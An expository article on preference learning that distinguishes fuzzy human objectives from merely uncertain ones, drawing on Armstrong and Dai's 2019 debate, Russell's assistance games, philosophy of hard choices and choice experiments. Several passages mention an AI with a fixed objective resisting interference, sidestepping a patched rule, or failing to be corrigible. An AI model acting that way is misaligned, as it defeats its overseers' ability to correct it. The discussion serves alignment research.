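# Fuzzy objectives and uncertainty about objectives in learning human preferences

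## The distinction and where it comes from

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their choices instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer specified in advance. Developers use it to fit large language models to their users, and many AI safety researchers hope it will also keep far more capable systems aligned with human interests. Such a system can fail to reach an exact answer for two reasons. It may not yet have enough information about what a person wants, or there may be no exact fact about what the person wants. In the second case, further study won't supply an exact answer, so someone has to decide on one.

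Suppose a host is planning a dinner and doesn't know whether a guest eats meat. He can ask her and find out. He also doesn't know whether she would rather sit at a noisy table of old friends or a quiet one of strangers. She has never thought about it, and which way she leaned would depend on how he phrased the question. Even if he knew everything about her, including her answer to every version of the question, he would still have no single ranking to act on. Her objective about meat is uncertain, meaning that it has an exact answer the host does not fully know. Her objective about company is fuzzy, because it has no exact answer even for someone who knows every fact, and making it exact would require a choice.

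Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the distinction in 2019, when Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned one of his proposals. Both took for granted certain ideas about utility, choice and probability.

### Learning a utility function

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell credits Daniel Bernoulli with the step in 1738 from valuing outcomes in money to valuing them by an inner quantity. He credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the 1944 axioms that underlie much of modern economics. An agent that is unsure how its actions will turn out takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

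Nobody can read these numbers off a person directly. A learner can observe choices, and it has to infer the numbers from them. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, builds much of its account on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model the chance that a person picks option A over option B depends only on the gap between their utilities, V_A and V_B:

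P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If two options have equal utility, the chance of choosing either is one half. A gap of 2 raises the chance of choosing the higher-utility option to about 88 per cent, and a very large gap makes that choice nearly certain. The model treats occasional choices of the lower-utility option as noise. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the gaps, so choices can't determine the zero point of the scale. Stanford's *Glossary* notes that choices in utility models typically don't determine the unit either, and the modeller has to set both by convention.

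One way to fit the model is to find the single set of utilities that makes the observed choices most probable. Stanford's slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe this method as fast and the most common, but it gives no measure of how far off the estimate may be. Bayesian inference instead considers many candidate utility functions. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before any evidence comes in. After each choice, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new distribution is the posterior.

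Suppose a travel assistant is considering two hypotheses about its user's preferences. Under the first, she cares mainly about time and values the train 2 units more than the bus. Under the second, she cares mainly about money and values the train 1 unit less than the bus. The assistant starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The user then takes the train. That choice had a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the assistant raises its probability for the first to 0.77. After two more train journeys, it reaches 0.97. The calculation assumes that one of the hypotheses was correct from the start and that the evidence increasingly favors it.

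Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies much the same method to language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores outputs. They then tune the language model to earn high scores. The Stanford textbook chapter *Inversion* explicitly states the assumption behind the standard models, which is that people have preferences and mathematics can represent them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* is more cautious about this assumption. It describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", as when someone has to say which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

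The usual data give little evidence of where the assumption fails. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators have to pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable. An annotator who is asked again later may pick the other one. A learner that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will attribute the reversal to imperfect rationality.

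### Russell's proposal

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build a machine, give it an objective and let it optimise. People seldom state an objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist anyone who might interfere with it. His current example is the social media recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks. He argues that such algorithms end up making users more predictable, when they should adapt to what users want.

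Russell replaces the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The proposal was circulating well before Armstrong and Dai's exchange. *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced a talk by Russell about "robots with uncertainty", and his book *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Russell finds it odd that the idea took so long. AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that a machine could have definite knowledge of the world, but they mostly kept treating the objective as given. They did this even for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where patients, relatives, doctors and insurers all have preferences that are initially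 unknown.

The proposal's formal version is the assistance game, in which an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. Like the travel assistant, the AI holds a probability distribution over candidate functions and updates it as the two interact. The person may behave differently because the AI is watching, for instance by trying to teach it. Russell reports a 2017 result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an AI uncertain about the person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let her switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues explain that this result depends on how uncertain the AI is and how rationally the person chooses.

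Russell adds a condition: an uncertain machine behaves differently from one with a fixed goal only if it might learn more about the objective. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the machine could average the candidate objectives into one definite objective and maximise that without losing anything.

### The exchange of 2019

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wanted to use uncertainty for a different purpose, to counter Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a stand-in measure to diverge from the real aim once somebody optimises it. In the textbook case, a company's owners and its manager both know roughly what success is but cannot easily measure it, so the owners reward a rising share price, and the manager produces one. With an AI, Armstrong argued, the problem is that what people want, which he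 writes as U, is hard to *define*. Their best attempt at writing it down, W, will leave things out, and if they patch it by forbidding some bad action, the AI will do the nearest thing that the patch still permits.

Armstrong's remedy was to give the AI W + Δ, where Δ encodes what people know about how badly W may fit U. The AI then treats "avoid X" as a fact about its makers, who gave X as one example of what they care about, and looks for the others instead of stepping around the rule. In Armstrong's example, a robot in a grid of squares infers from a penalty for crushing a baby that it should not crush the vases either. People also overrate their grasp of their own values, so the AI should track how often they have had to correct themselves and make Δ wider than they would. Armstrong wrote that if people did all this well, no Goodhart problem would remain.

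In the comments, Dai asked whether Δ was a probability distribution over U, a distribution over the difference between U and W, or some other mathematical object. He also asked how the AI would discover a mistake that its makers had entered as a certainty. If they had given a certain kind of computation a value of zero, with probability one, when it was in fact terrible, it was not clear to him how the AI could deduce that they were wrong. Armstrong conceded that this part of his post was more an aspiration than a worked-out design.

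Dai also suspected that Armstrong's approach would run into problems similar to those found by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. Taylor had examined several ways an AI might represent people's uncertainty about their own utility functions, and had concluded that none of them made the AI corrigible, that is, willing to accept correction. In a follow-up post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong wrote that the difficulty is that once the AI has resolved all its uncertainty about human values, there is nothing left.

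One could answer that the machine's uncertainty will never end. Russell seems to think so; *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a machine may go on learning about human preferences but "will never achieve complete certainty". This is a prediction about the evidence, so it is compatible with there being an exact answer that the machine never quite reaches.

Armstrong replied that he was not assuming that people know their utility functions, or that an AI that watched them for long enough would converge on one. He suggested that what he had been calling uncertainty might be better described as the known or learnt fuzziness of a concept. It differed from the uncertainty in Taylor's analysis because "knowing absolutely everything about the universe, about logic, and about human brains" would not resolve it. Dai asked whether anything ever would. Armstrong said not fully,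 and Dai objected that an AI might then waste vast resources on values that nobody has. Armstrong's aim was in any case more modest than Taylor's. He wanted an AI that would not maximise something narrow and wrong, and he said he was not offering a design for a corrigible one.

### Dogs, cats and labels

Armstrong explained what he meant using image recognition. A programmer trains a neural network on labelled examples so that it learns a boundary between photographs of dogs and other photographs. Perhaps that boundary should match the labels that people *would* give to any image they were shown. People cannot actually label every possible arrangement of pixels, and a network that matched only the training photographs would be useless because it would accept only near copies of them.

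A photograph in Armstrong's follow-up post undermines this suggestion. It apparently shows a cat, but people at the institute consistently got it wrong when he tried it on them. A sufficiently capable classifier might notice feline features that people overlook and correctly label the picture a non-dog. It would then have to overrule human labels to correctly apply a concept it learned from them. His other example is sillier but harder to get around. A close friend holds up a sign asking the viewer to label the picture a dog because his captors will then let him go, and many labellers would do it.

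Armstrong separates three things here:

- Uncertainty is the AI's ignorance of something in the world, and further knowledge can remove it. Which animal stood in front of the camera is a question of this sort. The owner could answer it.
- Fuzziness, in the post's definition, is how the AI resolves ambiguity between categories. The boundary may run tightly or loosely around the examples of dogs, and the classifier may push a doubtful image into one class or leave it ambiguous. Further knowledge does not help. With a cross between a dog and a wolf, one could sequence the whole genome and still have to decide whether the animal counts.
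- Extrapolation desiderata are the properties, formal or informal, that people would want the step from examples to new cases to have. They would want it, for example, not to copy a bias in the way someone gathered the photographs, and not to take a doctored picture of a panda for a gibbon.

These desiderata govern what Armstrong calls extrapolation choices, which are the designers' decisions about how to extend a preference they know from a few examples to new cases. Designers make many such choices, often without thinking of them as judgements about meaning. Examples include the size of the network, the contents of the training set, and whether to adjust the network after its first run.

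There is a fact about which animal the cat photograph shows, and the labellers got it wrong, so the photograph does not illustrate fuzziness. Calling their label a mistake depends on an earlier choice, that "dog" should describe the animal in the picture rather than the labeller's verdict. Correct labels fit both readings equally well, so the examples alone could not have settled which one to use.

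Armstrong uses "fuzziness" in two senses. In his reply to Dai, it means that a concept remains indefinite even with complete knowledge. In the follow-up post, it means the AI's way of dealing with indefiniteness. One can occur without the other, since designers may treat a fuzzy preference as exact or an exact preference as fuzzy. It is clearer to reserve the word for the first sense, so that an objective is fuzzy when it has no exact answer even once every fact is known, and to count the treatment of fuzziness among the extrapolation choices.

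### A hundred reflections on population ethics

The post's example for preferences proper comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If one world has a billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another has three billion with a wellbeing of 5 each, the larger world ranks higher by total wellbeing (15 billion to 10 billion) but lower by average wellbeing (5 to 10).

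Armstrong imagines a person, H, who has never really thought about population ethics. We run a hundred "reasonable" simulations in which H is introduced to the subject, vary the presentation slightly each time, and ask for H's opinion at the end. H endorses total utilitarianism in 45 runs, average utilitarianism in 15, and some compromise between them in 40.

The numbers look like probabilities, but they don't express uncertainty about which view H really holds. They would if H had settled on a view years ago and put it in a sealed letter, and an AI, going by what it knew of similar people, had given the three views probabilities of 45, 15 and 40 per cent. Anyone who opened the letter could then replace one of those figures with 100 and the others with 0. In Armstrong's case, H has no settled view to discover. The AI already knows where H would end up for each way of presenting the subject,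 and running the simulations again would give the same results. According to Armstrong, it is up to us to decide which presentation should count, or how to count them all together. We may round H's opinion off to total utilitarianism, or combine the three views in one of several ways.

The case depends on which presentations count as "reasonable", a word Armstrong himself puts in quotation marks, and a different selection might have produced different numbers. H may also have preferences about how to settle such questions. For example, she might trust what she concludes after long reflection over what she says at first. Armstrong sets these meta-preferences aside, remarking that they are probably ambiguous in a similar way. That is a guess, and someone who rejects it could still hope to recover an exact answer from H.

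Armstrong also thinks that real learning starts from something less tidy. People mostly have partial preferences, or lists of good and bad behaviour over a narrow range of circumstances, and someone has to turn these into weights on moral theories. This is the same problem as with the dog photographs. Armstrong holds that humans control this process entirely, and that they build their own meta-preferences into the result when they decide how to carry it out.

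Armstrong has three reasons for giving an AI a fuzzy objective even if rounding off is allowed. Designers may believe that a blend is a good way to settle competing values. They may be uncertain about an exact answer that does exist, and think it too dangerous to let the AI resolve that uncertainty. Or they may only want protection from Goodhart's law, without believing that the fuzziness is "real". The AI could have the same objective in all three cases, but the designers would have to defend it differently. If the blend is right in itself, they never have a reason to replace it. If it stands in for an exact answer that the AI might find, it is a known error that the designers accept for safety, and they should want to drop it once they have a safe way to get the answer. If it is a guard against Goodhart's law, the defence depends on the engineering claim that blends go wrong less badly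 under optimisation.

Armstrong's first post said that the important thing was to model human uncertainty and overconfidence correctly. After introducing the new terms, he said it was to model fuzziness and extrapolation desiderata correctly, along with any wishes people have about how to do the modelling and which of their errors they would want recognised as errors. On this view, uncertainty about the world still matters as a means, but getting the fuzziness right is part of the goal. This standard is demanding, and Armstrong admits that a system that met it would have had to detect that adversarial examples were a problem before anyone had conceived of them.

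In the thread under the first post, Armstrong told Dai that neither "uncertainty" nor "fuzziness" was necessarily the best description. He described an AI that separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones by finding patterns in human examples and constructing its own concepts, whose boundaries people do not and cannot know. Calling this a reduction in human uncertainty would suggest that the boundaries already existed, and he doubted that any Bayesian framework captured the work of drawing them well. He could also imagine fuzziness and uncertainty occurring together, with an AI arriving at a good and only slightly fuzzy measure of human preferences while people remain very unsure what that measure is.

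## Whether human preferences are fuzzy or only poorly known

Armstrong invented H, so he could stipulate that she had no settled view of population ethics. When a real person can't say which of two options she prefers, nobody can stipulate that she has no settled preference. Philosophers have argued about such cases mainly with examples like choosing a career, and economists have tried to find them in laboratory experiments.

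### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design. She has talked to people in both fields and knows the hours, the pay and the chances of success, but neither career seems better to her. She then learns that the law firm pays £500 a year more than she had thought. She would be glad of the money, but she is no closer to a decision. This suggests that she doesn't see the two careers as equally good, because if she did, even a slight improvement to law should settle the matter.

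Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes this as the traditional test for options that are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. The argument behind the test runs as follows:

1. Law is not better than design, and design is not better than law.
2. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £500 is still not better than design.
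4. If law and design were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than design.

If the two careers were equal, steps 2 and 4 would make the better-paid law job better than design, which contradicts step 3. So they aren't equal, and by step 1 neither is better. This violates completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Every utility function satisfies completeness because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If the argument is sound, no utility function describes the graduate's preferences, and a system that fits one to her choices will attribute to her a ranking she doesn't have.

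The conclusion applies to these two careers, not to income and creative freedom in general. The graduate could easily choose between a good law job and a design job that paid almost nothing, although that choice involves the same two values. Minor choices can also pass the test, such as Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

### Four explanations

Philosophers borrow some of their explanations from the study of vagueness, where the standard puzzle is about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Epistemicists hold that a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, and that people don't know what that number is. An epistemicist about careers says that law is better, worse or exactly as good for the graduate, and that she can't tell which.

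A semantic indeterminist thinks nothing has fixed the cut-off. People use the word "heap" in a way that leaves many cut-offs open, and a community that needs an exact one has to choose it. In the same way, everything the graduate thinks and says about a "better career" may be compatible with several ways of weighing income against freedom, some of which favor law and others design.

Those who believe in incomparability say that neither career is better, that the two aren't equal, and that no other relation of value holds between them, and they take all of this to be definitely true. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. She thinks the careers are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

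Only epistemicism makes the graduate's objective uncertain. On the other three accounts it is fuzzy, but there may still be a lot to learn about it. If Chang is right, for example, law and design are on a par for the graduate, and an AI could discover this and be confident of it. It would be a mistake for the AI to keep looking for the better option.

### The epistemicist's reply

An epistemicist can reject the argument at steps 1 and 3. The graduate knows that neither career *seems* better to her, but it doesn't follow that neither *is* better. Suppose that law is worth 50 units to her. Design also has an exact value, but as far as she can tell it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. The extra £500 adds one unit to law, which lowers the probability that design is better from 50 to 45 per cent. She still can't say which career is better, although there is a right answer. We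 should therefore expect someone who has sharp preferences but doesn't know exactly what they are to be insensitive to small improvements.

This explains her judgement better than it explains her choice. With these numbers, the expected value of design is 50, and the expected value of law has risen from 50 to 51. If she maximises expected utility, she should take the law job as soon as she hears about the money, even though she is still far from sure it is the better one. If she is still torn about what to *do*, the epistemicist has to add that she doesn't know her own expectations either, or that she isn't maximising anything. Both are plausible for a real person, but with enough such additions it becomes hard to imagine behaviour that would count against epistemicism.

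Wang answers with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. One of Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French against the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare, the choice would still have been hard. Wang concludes that the difficulty lies in the values themselves, reports that most philosophers in the field agree, and declines to argue the point against the epistemicist minority. But the example assumes only that the student knows the consequences. He might still not know how much each one matters to him.

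The greater difficulty for epistemicism is explaining what makes the answer sharp. If design is worth 53.2 units to the graduate and not 53.1, something about her presumably makes this so, such as what she would choose after more thought or how she would feel about each life ten years on. An AI could in principle learn such facts. An epistemicist may be right that there is an exact value beyond anything these facts could reveal. But then, once the AI knew the facts, it could learn nothing more from her, and someone would still have to choose a value, just as they would if her objective were fuzzy.

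### Chang on parity and machines

Chang's *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in the Oxford collection *AI Morality*, says that alternatives on a par are qualitatively different yet "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Typically each is better than the other in some respects. In a New Statesman column (2021), she blames the neglect of parity on treating values as quantities like length or weight. One plank must be longer than another, shorter, or the same length, but she thinks this pattern, which she calls trichotomy, does not hold for values. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she regards assuming trichotomy as a mistake that runs through ethics, law, economics and computer science.

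In her account, parity differs from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness because it never makes it permissible to settle a choice by tossing a coin. Someone facing uncertainty, she says, is in effect choosing between two black boxes and may pick at random. They may also pick at random between incomparable options, because reason gives no guidance about them, and they may tighten a vague concept arbitrarily. When options are on a par, a person should instead commit herself to one of them, which creates a reason for it that did not exist before. This poses a problem for preference learning. If the graduate commits herself to law and chooses it consistently from then on, a standard model will treat her later choices as evidence of what she preferred all along.

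The remark about coins overlooks that uncertain people usually know more than someone choosing between two black boxes. The graduate in the epistemicist's story doesn't know which career is better, but after the news about her pay she has a reason to take the law job and no reason to toss a coin. Wang also counts the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as hard, yet finds it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily. Perhaps tossing a coin is inappropriate for a career choice because so much is at stake.

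Chang proposes that developers build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, a grant from UKRI, the British research funding body, supports her work on such a design. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objected to her column, arguing that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as humans do. They do, but a system can weigh many considerations and still combine them into one score for each option, and one score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

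Wang shares Chang's worry but finds her treatment too general. He complains that she doesn't specify which AI systems she has in mind or what goes wrong if they can't identify a hard choice. He focuses on systems that pursue several objectives at once. Some combine the objectives using weights, so they always produce a winner or a tie. Others list the Pareto-optimal options, which are those that no alternative beats on one objective without losing on another. For the holiday, such a list would contain both Lisbon and Barcelona. But if the options were preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, the list would also contain both, because the second option does better on the objective of having cake. So neither method can separate hard choices from easy ones.

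### The accounts applied to AI development

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies the same four accounts to the question of what makes an AI system safe. It begins with a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a risky task.

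Further tests could establish how many errors Rekognition makes at every threshold, but not how many errors are compatible with calling it safe, or whether to judge it by what Amazon has agreed with its customers or by what it does to people who never agreed to anything. An epistemicist, as Dobbe and colleagues describe the position in their appendix, expects a correct ranking to exist even here. Their example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who proposed a function that scores how strongly a person ought to favor each option when she is unsure which moral theory is right. Dobbe and colleagues adopt parity, but they say they do so to have a lens on the problem, not because they think it is the superior philosophical position. They use it to identify moments when the people a system affects may clash, so that someone has to set new criteria. One is deployment, when developers decide whether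 people who dislike the system can leave it or only complain.

A longer version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, separates normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Normative uncertainty covers unknown features of the environment that a system has to learn. Normative indeterminacy is a lack of any prior standard or consensus. The paper then pairs three of the accounts with the feedback that their adherents tend to ask for:

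- Epistemicists favour preference learning, and the paper quotes Russell's three principles as an example.
- Believers in incomparability favour refusal, as when critics reject facial recognition outright.
- Semantic indeterminists, who expect different communities to mean different things by "fair", favour equitable outcomes and tools that measure bias between groups.

These pairings describe views that people tend to hold together, but the views don't strictly imply each other. Someone who rejects facial recognition may have a precise preference for a world without it. Preference learning doesn't require epistemicism either, as long as people can tell the system that they have no ranking. The authors had trouble sorting their own examples. In 2019 they used Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a "fundamental mathematical law" governs whom and what people care about to illustrate semantic indeterminacy.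 In 2021 they moved it to epistemicism, where it clearly belongs.

Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that Chang developed parity for a single agent, while they apply it to groups with different interests and unequal power. If a police chief definitely wants cameras and a resident definitely wants them banned, their city faces a hard choice that no survey will resolve, even though neither person has a fuzzy preference. Dobbe and colleagues make a good case that "safe" has no exact meaning for a city until somebody decides on one, but whether individuals have exact preferences is a separate question.

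### Asking differently, and asking again

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people's stated preferences can depend on the form of the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference while answering, and that different questions lead them to construct different ones.

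In most reversals, people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If they had sharp preferences and only made random slips, we would expect about as many reversals in the other direction. But a sharp preference combined with a bias would also produce this pattern. For example, a person asked for a price may start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. The reversals show that at least one of the two questions distorts the answer, but not that people lack a sharp preference.

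People also change their answers when the question stays the same. To test whether forgetfulness or a change of mood explains this, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked subjects to choose between gambles and repeated the questions in two ways. In some cases they spread the repetitions through the session. In others they asked the same question several times in a row, after telling the subjects they would. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), a theoretical paper that builds on the experiment, gives the number as three. A large majority of subjects switched in both conditions, and those who switched more in one tended to switch more in the other. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, put the share who switched at 70 per cent.

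Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain why a person gives different answers to the same question when she knows she is being asked it three times within a minute. *Deliberately Stochastic* takes the switching to be intentional. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain it well either, at least if people maximise expected utility. Someone who thinks that gamble A is probably a little better for her does best to choose A every time, because choosing B some of the time lowers her expected utility unless the two are exactly tied. She might still mix them if she wanted to avoid the regret of having been wrong three times.

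A person may also switch between options without having a fuzzy preference. As Nielsen and Rigotti point out, she may enjoy gambling, or may prefer a mixture of two options to either of them. Her preferences would then be complete, but an experiment that let her choose only one option or the other would make her look undecided. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), tried to separate the explanations. The choices of about half their subjects fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and mistakes couldn't account for the pattern. But in that model, preferences are incomplete because the person has no exact probability for an ambiguous event, so the incompleteness concerns the state of the world and not what she wants.

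### Measuring doubt

A more direct approach is to ask people how sure they are. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied people's doubt about which decision would maximise their own utility. VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* illustrates the method with a 70 per cent chance of winning $20. A participant might say the gamble is worth $13 to her. She then gives a range, say $11 to $15, that she is certain contains her best answer. If she has no doubt, she gives a single number.

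In experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their answers reacted too weakly to differences in probability, so their answers were closer to the middle of the scale. In gambles, they overvalued a small chance of winning and undervalued a large one.

People who have sharp preferences but are unsure of them could produce this result. The drift also appears when people estimate probabilities, so it can occur even when there is a correct answer. Enke, Graeber and colleagues, who used the measure in more than 30 experiments, define it as doubt about whether a decision was a person's best one given her preferences and information. They therefore assume that a best decision exists. Someone with no exact price for the gamble might also answer "$11 to $15", meaning that any price in the range would do, and the researchers would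 record her as uncertain.

### Letting people say that they don't know

Economists Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti tested whether people would report incomplete preferences if they had the chance. In their main experiment, 639 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. Each person compared each of these with a set of 25 gambles, for 50 questions in all. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. In another part of the session, they answered the same 50 questions but had to pick one gamble every time.

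The payment scheme gave people a reason to admit ignorance. Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any question they answered with "I don't know", and would then choose between two further gambles on their behalf. Guessing therefore risked giving the algorithm false information about their tastes.

Of the 639 people, 39 per cent said at least once that they didn't know. Those who did gave that answer 3.3 times out of 50 on average, and it made up only about 3 per cent of all answers. Subjects seem to have understood how it differed from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Ties were more common between similar gambles, and "I don't know" was more common between dissimilar ones.

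Ignorance of the world explains little of this incompleteness. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent used the "I don't know" option, but so did 36 per cent of those who felt certain. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the exact probability, and 37 per cent still used the option. They attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes, which here means imprecise attitudes to risk.

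"Imprecise tastes" can still mean two things. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't choose an insurance policy because she is "unsure of [her] risk tolerance". She could have an exact tolerance for risk that she doesn't know, or no exact tolerance. Telling her the probabilities removes her ignorance of the odds, but she may still not know her own tolerance. In another of their treatments, ignorance of the payoffs was enough to produce the same response. They hid some of the payoffs from 200 people, and 36 per cent said that they couldn't rank two gambles that each paid $14 or an unknown amount. The unknown amounts were $2 in one gamble and $5 in the other, so one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened. There was an exact answer, but the subjects didn't have the information to find it.

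To tell fuzzy preferences from poorly known ones, one could help people learn about their own attitudes by different routes and check whether each person's answer depended on the route. If it did, that would be evidence of a fuzzy preference. Nielsen and Rigotti did not attempt this.

They do offer a much higher estimate of incompleteness. When people had to choose, they went against a preference they had stated in the other part of the session 14 per cent of the time. If every such reversal counts as a sign of an incomplete preference, 98 per cent of subjects had one. But each person stated about 45 strict preferences, and someone who slipped at random on one question in fifteen would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal over 45 questions. People do slip, and even when one gamble paid more in every case, they ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time.

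Better evidence is that reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often answered with "I don't know". The correlation was 0.83 for one set of gambles and 0.80 for the other, so some comparisons are harder than others for almost everyone. But the Bradley–Terry model also predicts clusters of reversals, because in that model people with exact utilities are least consistent when two options are close in utility. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't distinguish incomplete preferences from random choice in these data.

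Forcing people to choose also made them less coherent. Their choices violated transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, in 4.0 per cent of cases. When people could say that they were indifferent or didn't know, their strict preferences violated it in 1.7 per cent of cases, or 3.3 per cent counting violations that involved ties. The improvement was real but modest. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in questions as simple as theirs. They expect more incompleteness in harder questions, and choosing a career is much harder than choosing between the bets in their study.

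The share of people who admit to incomplete preferences depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, it was about 10 per cent when saying "I do not know" handed the decision to the experimenter, and 87 per cent when people could mark a preference as unsure but still had to give an answer. When Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people a choice of headsets, 35 per cent paid a small fee to decide at the end of the session. Paying to wait makes most sense for someone who expects to work out what she wants, and the researchers describe such behaviour as "hesitant/not-yet-rational". So this result fits uncertainty at least as well as fuzziness.

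### Conflict and cycles

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental paper on choice under uncertainty, found both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same data. Most theories drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. One popular way of describing a fuzzy preference gives a person several utility functions and says she prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. This allows gaps in her ranking, but her preferences can't form cycles. If people's preferences really have both gaps and cycles, this description leaves out the cycles.

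Cycles in a few choices are weak evidence that a person's underlying preferences are cyclic. Someone who values three options equally and picks at random between each pair will appear intransitive a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. Only cycles that persist, or that occur more often than noise would produce, count against the person having a sharp ranking.

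*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options, and no settled way of combining them. The paper distinguishes two states in which she can't decide. She is indifferent when none of her priorities favours either option, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is in conflict when strong priorities point in opposite directions, as when the trolley will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, her recorded choice doesn't show which state she was in.

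Their model also contains a source of inconsistency that involves neither ignorance nor fuzziness. Someone may want the rule that steers the trolley to avoid placing harm disproportionately on a protected group. Whom she would spare in one accident then depends on whom the rule spares in all the others. A question about a single accident leaves out that information, so she has to guess, and her guesses may vary even though she could rank complete rules without hesitation.

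In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a learner could need considerably fewer questions if people could report that they were undecided. The modellers chose which conflicts the simulated people had, so the result indicates what a developer would gain by offering this option if real people are like them, but not how many are.

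## When a fuzzy objective and an uncertain one lead to different choices

If a system must act on someone's behalf once, immediately, and can learn nothing more about her, it makes no difference whether her preferences are fuzzy or only poorly known, because the same calculation can handle both. The distinction matters when the system can ask her a question, wait, or try something and see how she reacts.

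### Where the two coincide

Suppose a system with an uncertain objective has candidate utility functions U_1, U_2 and so on, and gives each a probability, or credence, of p_i. If the candidates are on a common scale, the expected utility of an option x is

p_1 U_1(x) + p_2 U_2(x) + …

Designers who think the objective is fuzzy may instead build a mixture, which is a sum of the same functions weighted by how much each one counts. If these weights equal the credences, the two sums are the same for every option, so both systems rank the options alike. A system that mixed H's three views on population ethics in proportion to her answers would make the same single choice as one that was guessing at the view in the sealed letter. Armstrong says in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* that a very fuzzy mixture looks like the utility function of someone who is very uncertain.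 If the designers combine the functions in some way other than adding them, the two systems can differ even on a single choice.

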